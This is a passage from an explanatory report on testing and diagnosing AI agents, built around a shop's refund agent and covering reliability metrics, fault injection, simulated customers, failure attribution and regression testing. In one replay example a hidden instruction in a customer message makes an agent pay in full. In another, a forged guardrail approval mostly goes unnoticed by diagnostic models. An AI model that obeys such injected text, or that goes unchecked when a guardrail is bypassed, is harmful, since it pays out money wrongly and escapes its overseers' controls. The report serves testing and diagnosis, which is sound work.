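| | Resources | Whether runs have similar costs and durations | 0.68–0.81 |
| **Robustness** | Faults | Share of normal accuracy that remains when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same, when field names and data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | The same, when the instructions have new wording | 0.76–0.96 |
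| **Predictability** | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| **Safety** | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

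The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the models, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

The conclusion depends partly on how the score is built. Even the least robust model scored 0.84 for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Calibration did improve noticeably in recent models. Outcome consistency needs the most careful reading because it scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent gets 1 if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 1 again if it fails in all five. The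 least accurate model scored 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate one, because it failed so consistently. For the refund agent, pass^k is more useful because it rewards only consistent success.

The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. On tau-bench, most models' ratings were almost useless for telling which tasks had gone wrong, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The shop should therefore not use the agent's confidence ratings to decide which refunds go to a person, unless it has tested that rule. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on tau-bench as judged by GPT-4o, but the researchers had not validated its verdicts against people's.

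Reliability also depended on the type of work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on one of the two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. An agent that scores well on airline bookings may not score well on refunds.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

The previous section described using fault injection to test single tools. In a system-level test, engineers check whether the customer still gets the right result after a tool fails.

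Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. However, the test was milder than the 20% suggests. In their pseudocode, the injection software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error. The retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and a fault reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. In addition, nine in ten faults were explicit errors, such as timeouts, which agents usually notice.

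Kraishan's experiment, which supplied the detection rates in the previous section, is a harder test. It uses tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings run as ordinary programs. A layer around the tools injects one fault per run: the call times out, the tool disappears, a parameter is renamed, or the call succeeds but returns a wrong value. The wrong value appears only in the result the agent sees, and the environment itself stays correct.

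The design separates four things that a single success rate would combine: whether the agent treats the result as a problem, whether it changes its next action, whether it keeps calling the same tool, and whether it recovers. A run counts as recovered if it ends in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Because a model's runs can differ even without a fault, Kraishan also compared pairs of fault-free runs, which ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The 59.6% recovery rate after a timeout would suggest on its own that timeouts ruin four runs in ten, but it is only 3.7 percentage points below that baseline.

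| Fault | Treated as a problem | Ended in the fault-free state | Called one tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | 0.0 |
| **Timeout** | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| **Missing tool** | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| **Renamed parameter** | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| **Wrong value** | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

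Only the missing tool, which retrying cannot fix, clearly reduced recovery. The wrong value had little apparent effect on this measure, which covers only the environment. If the order lookup returns the wrong delivery date, the agent can leave the database correct and still tell the customer that the 30 days have passed. A system-level test with quiet faults therefore has to grade the reply as well as the final state.

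Extra reasoning made no clear difference to how often models recovered. Across three matched pairs, the reasoning version treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than its counterpart, but changed its next action 10.4 points more often. A limit of 15 tool calls ended 27% of the 1,920 trials, and the models are no longer current, so the design is more useful to the shop than the exact rates.

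To apply it, the engineers run the kettle task several times without faults and several times with each fault. They also have to decide what counts as success when the normal outcome is impossible. If the payment tool has disappeared, the agent should pass the request to a person and tell the customer that the refund has not gone out yet. A grader that accepted only a $64 refund would mark that run as a failure, even though the agent did the right thing.

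### How the harness and the machine change the score

A system-level test measures everything involved in the run. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows this because many developers have entered the same model with different harnesses. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, each task consists of an instruction, an isolated environment and a test script.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's score ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, another coding harness. With the benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, it scored 62.9%. The researchers work for Tessl, a tool vendor, and so have a commercial interest in showing that harnesses matter, but the scores come from a public leaderboard.

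The gap of almost 22 points may not be due to the harness alone. Gorinova and colleagues note that developers can also set how much computation a model spends on an answer, and that leaderboards often omit this setting. The best harness depends on the task. Switching to Claude Code sharply raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, but on Terminal-Bench, Claude Code ranked last of the nine harnesses for Opus 4.6.

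A shop therefore can't choose a model from a leaderboard and assume the score will hold in its own harness. It also has to retest whatever a change to a prompt, tool or policy could affect, as Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026).

The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six settings for memory and processing power, with the same model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a trial as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

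Two effects produced this gap. As resources increased to three times the recommended level, crashes and other infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change significantly because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because the agent could use methods that needed more memory. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory before writing any code, while models that implemented the mathematics themselves could continue.

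The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. Chance variation adds to the differences caused by setup, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set its limits. In version 4.0, every task has an eight-hour limit, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Its version numbers also show whether an update changed the agent's environment, which requires running the trials again, or only a grader, which requires only regrading the old trials. The shop could adopt the same rule if it stores the trace and final state of every trial.

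Faulty tasks can change scores more than machine limits do. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. A flawed test can therefore still identify the better of two agents, even if it gives a poor estimate of how often either succeeds.

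The refund agent needs little memory, so time limits are more likely to affect its score. If the sandbox ends every conversation after two minutes, a refund can fail only because the model's provider responded slowly. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, possibly because of slow responses, though it has not measured the effect. When the shop compares two versions, it should alternate their trials on the same machines instead of running one on Monday morning and the other on Sunday night.

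### Simulated customers and real people

The simulated customer is harder to make realistic than the database. Researchers can check how realistic it is by replacing it with people and keeping everything else the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes this comparison on 165 tau-bench tasks, with the same agent and the same check of the final database.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If the shop upgrades its simulated customer between two tests, the refund agent can seem to improve even though it hasn't changed.

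They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With a simulated customer, the agent's success rate on these tasks had averaged 50%, with three tasks at each of six rates from 0% to 100%. With American participants, it averaged 45.2%. The averages are fairly close, but the results at each difficulty level differed more. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where its success rate had been 60%, the rate fell to 39.0%.

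Chance explains some of this. Five simulated runs give only a rough success rate, and an agent that fails a task in all five may still succeed at it occasionally. With three tasks per level, one unusual task can also shift the result considerably. The agent and the original simulated customer were both GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may imitate people better.

The simulated customers were also more polite than the people and asked more questions. An agent that doesn't state the refund amount may pass the test because the simulated customer asks for it, while a real customer would leave the chat without asking.

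The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points across difficulty levels, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Testing with only simulated customers would have missed both problems.

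The shop can still use simulated customers for the hundreds of conversations it needs to compare versions, as long as it keeps the customer model and its instructions fixed. Before relying on the success rate, the shop should ask people who didn't build the agent and who write like its customers to play the customer in a sample of the same tasks. Where their conversations turn out differently from the simulated ones, the engineers can read both and correct the simulated customer's instructions. For example, if people leave without asking about the amount, the simulated customer should sometimes do the same.

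## Tracing a failure to the part that caused it

A system-level test may show that the shop's refund agent fails one run in seven. To reduce that rate, the engineers have to find out which part is causing the failures, and the parts' separate scores aren't enough to identify it.

### How the scores of the parts combine

Suppose a refund takes five steps that must all succeed: finding the order, finding the policy, verifying the customer, requesting the refund and writing the reply. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds 0.97^5 ≈ 86% of the time. For the run to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

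If later checks repair half of each step's errors, the share of steps left with an error falls from 3% to 1.5%, and the run succeeds 0.985^5 ≈ 93% of the time. This halves the shop's failures without improving any of the five steps.

In practice, steps are seldom independent. For example, a customer with merged accounts may cause failures at several steps of the same run. Five steps that each succeed 97% of the time can therefore give an overall success rate anywhere from 85%, if no two failures fall in the same run, to 97%, if all the failures fall in the same 3% of runs.

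Even that range assumes that a step works as well in a full run as in its own test, where its input is always correct. In a full run, the refund request depends on whatever the policy search returned. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an early bad decision may only become visible many steps later. If the engineers score each step from full traces, one bad search can make the refund amount and the reply wrong, so three parts look faulty when only one is. The agent can also fail when every part passes its own test, as it did when the order lookup reported prices in cents and the agent requested $6,400 for a kettle.

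Parts can also compensate for each other. Suppose the policy search often misses the rule against refunds on clearance goods, but the order lookup happens to label those orders "final sale". The agent refuses correctly, and nobody notices the weak search. Then an engineer shortens the lookup's output to save money and drops the label. The lookup still passes its tests, but the agent starts refunding clearance goods.

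In experiments on altered tool calls, Yang and colleagues found that an apparent improvement did harm. They replaced the sentence naming the shell in a tool's description with an account of the route a command takes to its program. The new text gave the model more information about a real hazard, yet Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed 36 of 67 tasks with it, down from 50. The model began joining its commands with `&&`, which Windows PowerShell 5.1 rejects, and it failed all 15 tasks that involved a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). With a different shell, the same kind of description made almost no difference.

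Making an agent easier to diagnose can also make it perform worse. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) required an agent to label each step and record which earlier steps it depended on. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent solved 75.0% in this format, while the same model solved 88.1% when it reasoned freely. On a web-search benchmark, however, the structured agent did better than the free one. The model used for mathematics, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, is also old and small. Even so, a team that changes how its agent reports its steps should rerun the system-level tests.

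### Whether the parts deserve scores of their own

Gorinova and colleagues argue that a score for the whole system shows that something failed but not what to fix. A coding agent may work for hours on a task and get only a pass or fail at the end. If it fails, the fault may lie in the instructions, a tool, an automatic reviewer or the way the system divided up the work. To find it, developers have to remove or replace parts one at a time and repeat the long runs, and in practice they choose what to try by intuition. Gorinova and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to score the components too.

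They agree that end-to-end scores are necessary, but answer the objection that only these scores reflect real use by noting that software engineers long ago settled on having both unit tests and integration tests. To the objection that separate scores cost too much, they reply that teams already lose more by crediting improvements to the wrong part and choosing systems on misleading evidence. They give no figures for either side of this comparison, so their reply is plausible but not demonstrated.

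A harder objection is that a component score is useless unless it predicts the outcome. The cloud agent that secured an exposed storage bucket did so with few of the memories its testers considered necessary, so a team might have spent a month improving its memory search without improving the outcome. Gorinova and colleagues similarly consider intermediate signals, such as automated code reviews, useful when they predict or improve later results, such as how often developers have to undo a change.

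The shop can check whether a score meets this condition. Suppose the shop has 400 graded runs and knows for each one whether the policy search returned every passage the agent needed.

| | Runs | Correct outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search complete** | 360 | 342 | 95% |
| **Search incomplete** | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| **All runs** | 400 | 372 | 93% |

The agent fails more often when the search is incomplete, but the incomplete search may not be the cause. Complicated requests could be hard for both the search and the model. To find out which explanation is right, the engineers insert the missing passages by hand into the 40 incomplete cases and rerun them. They also rerun the same 40 without the added passages, since some results will change by chance.

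If the inserted passages raise the success rate to 95%, the search is a cause, and a perfect search would lift the agent's overall rate from 93% to 95%. If the rate stays near 75%, the engineers should look for another cause, however poor the search's recall is. The estimate is rough with only 40 runs, because 30 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 86%. Rerunning each case several times would narrow that range, but the runs would still cover only 40 different requests.

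Component scores are good for locating a fault quickly, provided that someone has already shown that changing only that component changes the outcome. This link needs checking again after a large change to the agent, because a new model may succeed despite an incomplete search that made the old one fail.

### Diagnosing one failed refund

Diagnosis starts from the trace, and a team without one may be unable to find the cause of a failure. Ge and colleagues describe this problem in Anthropic's Research system, in which a lead agent delegates searches to several other agents and combines their findings. Users reported that the system missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the agents wrote poor queries, chose poor sources or ran into failing tools, since each of these leaves the same gap in the final answer. After adding tracing in production, they could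 locate the failures and fix the causes.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle receives $46 when the policy entitles her to $64. The engineers read the trace from the beginning.

| Step | What the trace contains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lookup for order 5521 returns a $64 kettle, delivered nine days ago. | Correct |
| 2 | The model searches the policy for "return kettle". | Wrong, because it leaves out the damage |
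| 3 | The search returns the passage on unwanted goods, which deducts an $18 fee. | A fair result for that query |
| 4 | The customer passes the identity check. | Correct |
| 5 | The model requests a refund of $46. | Follows from the passage |
| 6 | The guardrail allows the request, and the payment goes out. | Correct for the amount requested |
| 7 | The reply announces a refund of $46. | Accurate |

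The wrong amount first appears in step 5, but the first wrong step is the query in step 2. It is still only a hypothesis that the query caused the wrong amount, because the model might have deducted the fee whatever the search returned.

To test it, the engineers restore the sandbox to its state after step 1, replace the query with "refund for goods that arrived damaged", and let the agent continue from there. Researchers use the same idea to define the cause of a failure. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, a method for finding such steps, call step *t* a decisive error if replacing its action with a feasible correct one, and rerunning everything after it, turns the failure into a success. The root cause is then

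*t*\* = min{*t* : *t* is a decisive error},

the earliest step with that property. The minimum matters because the engineers could also have rescued the run at step 5 by correcting the amount. That would have repaired one refund and left the faulty query to cause the next one.

One successful replay proves little, because the agent might have written a better query on a second attempt anyway. The engineers therefore run 20 replays with the corrected query and 20 in which the model tries step 2 again. If 19 of the corrected runs pay $64 and only 6 of the others do, correcting the query caused the improvement.

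If the corrected query doesn't change the outcome, the engineers move along the trace and swap parts. When the search still returns the passage on unwanted goods, they insert the right passage by hand. If the refund is then $64, the search is at fault. If the model deducts the fee even with the right passage, they can remove the agent's memory, which may hold a note about an earlier fee, or try another model. If the model requests $64 but the payment provider receives $46, the fault is somewhere between the model and the provider.

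Engineers should leave each repair in place while they try the next, because one fault can hide another. Yang and colleagues studied 69 failures in which a command could be damaged at two successive points on its way to a program. Repairing only the later point fixed none of the runs, repairing only the earlier one fixed 31, and repairing both fixed all 69. An engineer who tried the later repair alone and withdrew it after seeing no effect would have wrongly concluded that the later point was not at fault.

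After finding the step that caused the failure, the shop still has to choose a fix. It could explain in the search tool's description that queries should mention damage, or it could make the search also use the customer's own message. Either way, the shop keeps the failed run as a permanent test.

### Asking a model to find the wrong step

Traces take time to read, and a long one can contain hundreds of steps, so much recent research gives the log of a failed run to a judge model and asks it to find the error. The usual benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains failed runs of multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The algorithm-generated runs average 9 steps and the hand-crafted ones 29.

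Early results were poor. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) reports that a judge reading the whole log at once found the exact step that caused the failure in about 15% of the short runs, compared with 19% for a random guess. In the paper's own method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 plays three analysts with different instructions. They read a version of the log that becomes more condensed with distance from the step being examined, and then vote. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a plain prompt.

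| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, three analysts | 67% | 27% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

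The newer models find the step in about half of the short runs, which is real progress, but in well under half of the long ones, where help would be most valuable. The table isn't enough to rank them, because the percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with a test set of only about 63 short and 28 long runs, so a single long run changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. The three-analyst method was also tested on a different set of runs.

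When Banerjee and colleagues' analysts also knew the correct answer to the original task, they came within five steps of the error in 61% of the long runs. This is less helpful than it sounds, because a window of five steps on either side covers 11 steps, more than a third of an average long run.

Part of the difficulty may lie in getting the answer out of the model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models encode more about a failure than they report. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models as the models read the logs. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the classifier picked the right step in 48% of the short runs, while the model itself named it in only 14% with the best of three prompts. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because it learned from labelled examples from the same benchmark and the prompted model saw none.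 The classifier could have learned patterns such as where in a run the errors tend to fall.

Jin and colleagues also train on internal activations, using 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. Their method beats the strongest competitor on Who&When by 5.65 points on the short runs and 9.19 on the long ones. The model that reads the log has to be open, but the agent that produced the log can run on any model.

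*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, since choosing the decisive step can take a lot of expertise. In the $46 refund case, one annotator might blame the model for writing a vague query, and another might blame the search for ignoring the customer's message. A judge that disagrees with the label in such a case isn't clearly wrong.

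#### What the log leaves out

A judge can only use what the log contains. Yang and colleagues tested this on 102 failed commands from real work sessions, where two human annotators had agreed on the cause of each failure. In 56 cases, the model had written a valid command and something between the model and the program had changed it. Yang and colleagues gave the logs to Qwen2.5-72B, using each of the three prompting methods from Who&When.

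| Method | Blamed the path correctly (of 56) | Blamed the path wrongly (of 46) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Step by step | 29 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Binary search | 25 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Record of what each stage received | 54 | 1 | 0.77 |

Agreement with the annotators was barely above chance. The judge that read the whole log attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model. The step-by-step judge attributed failures to the path almost as often when the path was not the cause (43%) as when it was (52%). Qwen2.5-72B is an old model, and a current one might infer more from an odd error message. But it would still have to guess, because an ordinary log records the command as the model wrote it and the result that came back, but not what the program received.

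The last row is their own comparison of sent and received commands, which uses no model and takes about a tenth of a second. For the refund agent, the equivalent is to record the payment request when the model writes it and again when the provider receives it.

### Injecting faults to test the diagnosis

Human labels are unnecessary if the tester causes the failure. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, so the error's location is known. It produced 12,326 failed runs this way from 26 benchmarks. *AgenTracer* uses replay and injected faults to label training data for a model with 8 billion parameters. On Who&When, this model outperforms much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18%. However, injected errors may differ from those an agent makes by itself, so good results on injected errors need to be confirmed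 on natural ones.

Those datasets cover mistakes by the agents, while AgentChaosBench, described in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026), covers faults in the software around them. It uses five applications, such as a database assistant and a recruitment assistant, each made up of three to five agents. The researchers ran every application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, for a total of 275 runs, 25 of them free of faults. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B. The faults include a tool that fails, a tool that responds 15 seconds late, a corrupted result, a call that repeats in a loop, a task sent to the wrong agent and a guardrail that approves a request it should block.

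The researchers then removed every sign of the injection from the traces and asked five models to identify the fault and the affected part. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with 9% for random guessing. It identified the affected part in 31% and got both right in 22%. The other four, Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, did worse. The study did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

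Results varied greatly with the type of fault. DeepSeek-v4-pro's three best guesses included a failed tool in 24 of 25 cases, because the trace contains an explicit error, but included the bypassed guardrail in only 1 of 25. A forged approval looks just like a real one, and the models usually reported that nothing was wrong. In the refund agent, the same fault would let through a $240 refund that the guardrail should have held for a member of staff.

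Giving a model a second trace, from a normal run on the same input, helped it identify some faults. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked the right fault in its top three more often, by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools. The second trace didn't help with the bypassed guardrail. A reader has to know the rule to notice that fault, so the shop should use code to compare every approved amount with $100.

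Code would also do better than a model on some faults that leave a plain sign. The benchmark's own quality check identifies a loop when the same tool is called three or more times with the same input. DeepSeek-v4-pro included the loop among its three guesses in only 2 of 25 cases, though the trace summary it read listed the number of repeated calls. Zhang and colleagues left a rule-based detector for future work, so nobody has measured how well one would do on the whole benchmark. For repeated calls and long delays, at least, the shop has little reason to start with a model.

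When it does use one, it should condense the trace. A typical full trace in the benchmark is about 108,000 tokens long (tokens are the units of text that models process), and the longest is about 638,000. The researchers reduced each operation to one line with its type, duration, output size, number of repeats and a short preview. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored slightly better on the condensed traces than on the full ones (24.8% against 21.6%), and the cost of all 275 runs fell from $16.45 to $1.91.

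The shop can use the same design to test its own diagnostic tools. The engineers delay a response, supply a wrong policy passage and disable a guardrail in runs of the kettle task. They then check whether their alerts, or a colleague who hasn't been told about the faults, can find each one in the trace.

### Automating the replay

A judge model only reads about the failure, whereas a replay changes something and shows the result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) automates the procedure used in the $46 refund example. In the paper's own example, also about a refund, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and pay in full. The agent finds the order, decides to follow the instruction, pays out the money and tells the customer. The payment call does the damage, but it only carries out the decision made in the step before.

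At a chosen step, the software can let the model decide again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation so far, or switch to another model. It then runs the agent from that step many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. Letting the model decide again is the basic test, because an engineer doesn't have to supply a correct answer.

Rerunning the agent from the order lookup also reruns every later decision, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the last step where a new attempt still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Once the agent has decided to refund, repeating the payment call no longer helps, so Shah attributes the failure to the decision.

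This rule can select a different step from the Who&When definition, which selects the earliest decisive error. In the $46 refund, suppose that the agent notices the crack and requests $64 in half of the new attempts at step 5. Shah's rule would then select step 5, the last chance to recover, even though the trouble began with the query in step 2. Both answers are useful, since the shop could improve the query or add a check on the amount, so a score that counts one of them as wrong understates how useful the method is.

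Some failures require two errors. The $134 refund happened because a confirmation went missing and the model then changed the amount. Correcting either error would have prevented the refund, so a method that examines one step at a time assigns the full blame to each. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed in place.

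If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong in 30% of new attempts, then redoing both steps gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Keeping one of the original errors raises the rate to 30%, and keeping both raises it to 100%. An error therefore adds 21 percentage points if it is the first one kept and 70 if it is the second. Each step's share is the average over the two orders, (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. In an artificial test case with these values, Shah's software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and close to zero for a third step that had no influence.

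Shah's validation uses only artificial cases with a known cause and excludes tools with real side effects. Yang and colleagues tried the method on failed tasks from their benchmark, making eight new attempts at each step. At least one attempt succeeded in 12 of the 67 tasks where something had altered a command, and in 29 of the 53 where nothing had. A successful attempt therefore did not indicate an altered command. The method repeats the model's decisions, but even when the model decides correctly, its command is altered in the same way each time.

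Bonagiri and colleagues have a model propose three small changes to each step of a failed run, and they count the step as responsible if at least one change leads to success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across four benchmarks, using Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On three of the benchmarks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. They reran the corrected attempts only on MBPP, the programming benchmark, where the method repaired 41.2% of failures. Asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3%, but with larger edits.

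Requiring only one success in three tries is also too lenient when an agent's runs vary. If the refund agent would pay the right amount in 30% of new attempts anyway, a useless correction has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of at least one success in three tries. The engineers guard against this with their second group of 20 replays, which measures how often the agent succeeds without the correction.

Replaying every step 20 times takes 140 partial runs for the seven-step $46 refund, and would take 580 for a 29-step failure. For an ordinary complaint, it is usually enough for an engineer to read the trace and replay only the one or two steps that look wrong.

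## Running tests on every change and deciding whether to release

The engineers rewrote the description of the policy search tool to fix the $46 refund. The new wording could also break queries that used to work, so they have to rerun tests the agent has already passed. Every later change carries the same risk, and people forget to run tests by hand.

### Changes that must start the tests

Software teams use continuous integration, a system that runs tests automatically whenever an engineer commits (saves) a change to the shared code. For an agent, the system also has to run tests when things other than code change.

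| Change | What can go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions to the model** | A sentence about tone makes the agent skip a question. | Single decisions and whole tasks |
| **Tool descriptions** | The model picks another tool or fills in an argument differently. | Single decisions and whole tasks |
| **Harness code** | A parser or guardrail alters a valid request. | Component tests, then whole tasks |
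| **Model version** | Any decision can change. | Everything |
| **Retrieved data, such as the refund policy** | The search misses a new passage, or a task's expected answer is now wrong. | Search tests and the tasks that rely on the policy |
| **Graders** | Scores move although the agent is the same. | The human-labelled examples and stored traces |

The shop can catch most of these changes by keeping the instructions, tool descriptions, policy text, grader prompts and exact model version in the same repository as the code, so that every edit to them is a commit. But a manager may edit the live policy page directly, or a provider may alter a model without changing its name. AWS's guidance *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns that teams that measure quality only at release miss such upstream updates. A nightly test run catches them because it doesn't depend on a commit.

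Changes to the grader are easy to overlook. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied judge models that rate search results, and counted how many of an older version's correct judgements a newer version got wrong. GPT-5 Mini got 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements wrong, or 11.5% with a different grading prompt, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got 2.3% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong. A team that upgrades its judge therefore can't compare new scores with old ones until it has regraded some of the old traces with the new judge.

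### What runs when

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* advises running the full suite on every commit and blocking deployment on failure. Whether this is practical for a team depends on how much each trial costs and how long it takes. In this example, the shop has 200 tasks and a sandbox that can run 20 conversations at once. Each simulated conversation with the refund agent takes two minutes and costs 10 cents, including the simulated customer and the judge.

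| When | What runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each commit** | 600 component tests with scripted model replies | 1 minute | Almost nothing |
| **Before a merge into the shared version** | The same tests, 20 saved decisions with 10 live replies each, and 40 whole tasks once | 6 minutes | $6 |
| **Every night** | All 200 tasks, three trials each | 1 hour | $60 |
| **Before a release** | All 200 tasks, five trials each, on both the old and the new version | 3 hours 20 minutes | $200 |

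If the engineers make 30 commits a day, running the pre-release tests on each one would cost $6,000 and take 100 hours of testing per day. The shop would do better to block a commit only when it fails the cheap tests, and accept that it may learn of some faults a day late. If a nightly run finds failures after ten merges, the engineers can rerun the failing tasks on the version from the middle of the day, then keep halving the range until they find the merge that caused the problem. Each step needs several trials.

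The cost of a trial varies widely between agents. The 7,605 trials in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cost $227, or about 3 cents each, but the paper estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run with a frontier model. At those prices, running 100 trials of each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000, so a team would need to know how much information each extra trial adds.

### How precise a pass rate is

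Suppose the agent passes 45 of 50 tasks, or 90%. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary between samples of tasks, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or 4.2 percentage points. A 95% margin is about twice that, or 8 points either way, so the result is consistent with an agent that handles anywhere from 82% to 98% of requests.

Comparing two versions is harder because both scores are uncertain. To tell a true rate of 90% from one of 85%, the number of independent runs per version is

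*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. At 10 cents a run, 1,360 runs cost the shop $136. But the runs are independent only if each version gets 680 different requests, and writing those requests would take far longer than running them.

#### What repetition buys

Repeating the same 50 tasks is easier, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of tasks, since some are harder than others, and the other from the agent's varying performance on the same task. With *K* trials of each of *n* tasks,

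standard error = √((between-task variance + within-task variance/*K*) / *n*).

If the between-task variance is 0.04 and the within-task variance is 0.05, one trial of each of the 50 tasks gives the standard error of 4.2 points from above. Five trials per task reduce it to 3.2 points, and ten reduce it to 3.0. More trials can't reduce it below √(0.04/50), or 2.8 points, because the shop's tests would still cover only 50 kinds of request. Running 200 different tasks once each gives 2.1 points and takes 200 runs, compared with 500 for ten trials of 50 tasks.

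Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If 40 of the shop's 200 tasks are rewordings of the kettle complaint, an agent that mishandles cracked kettles may fail all 40. When Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test with several questions on each passage, grouping the questions by passage, it tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

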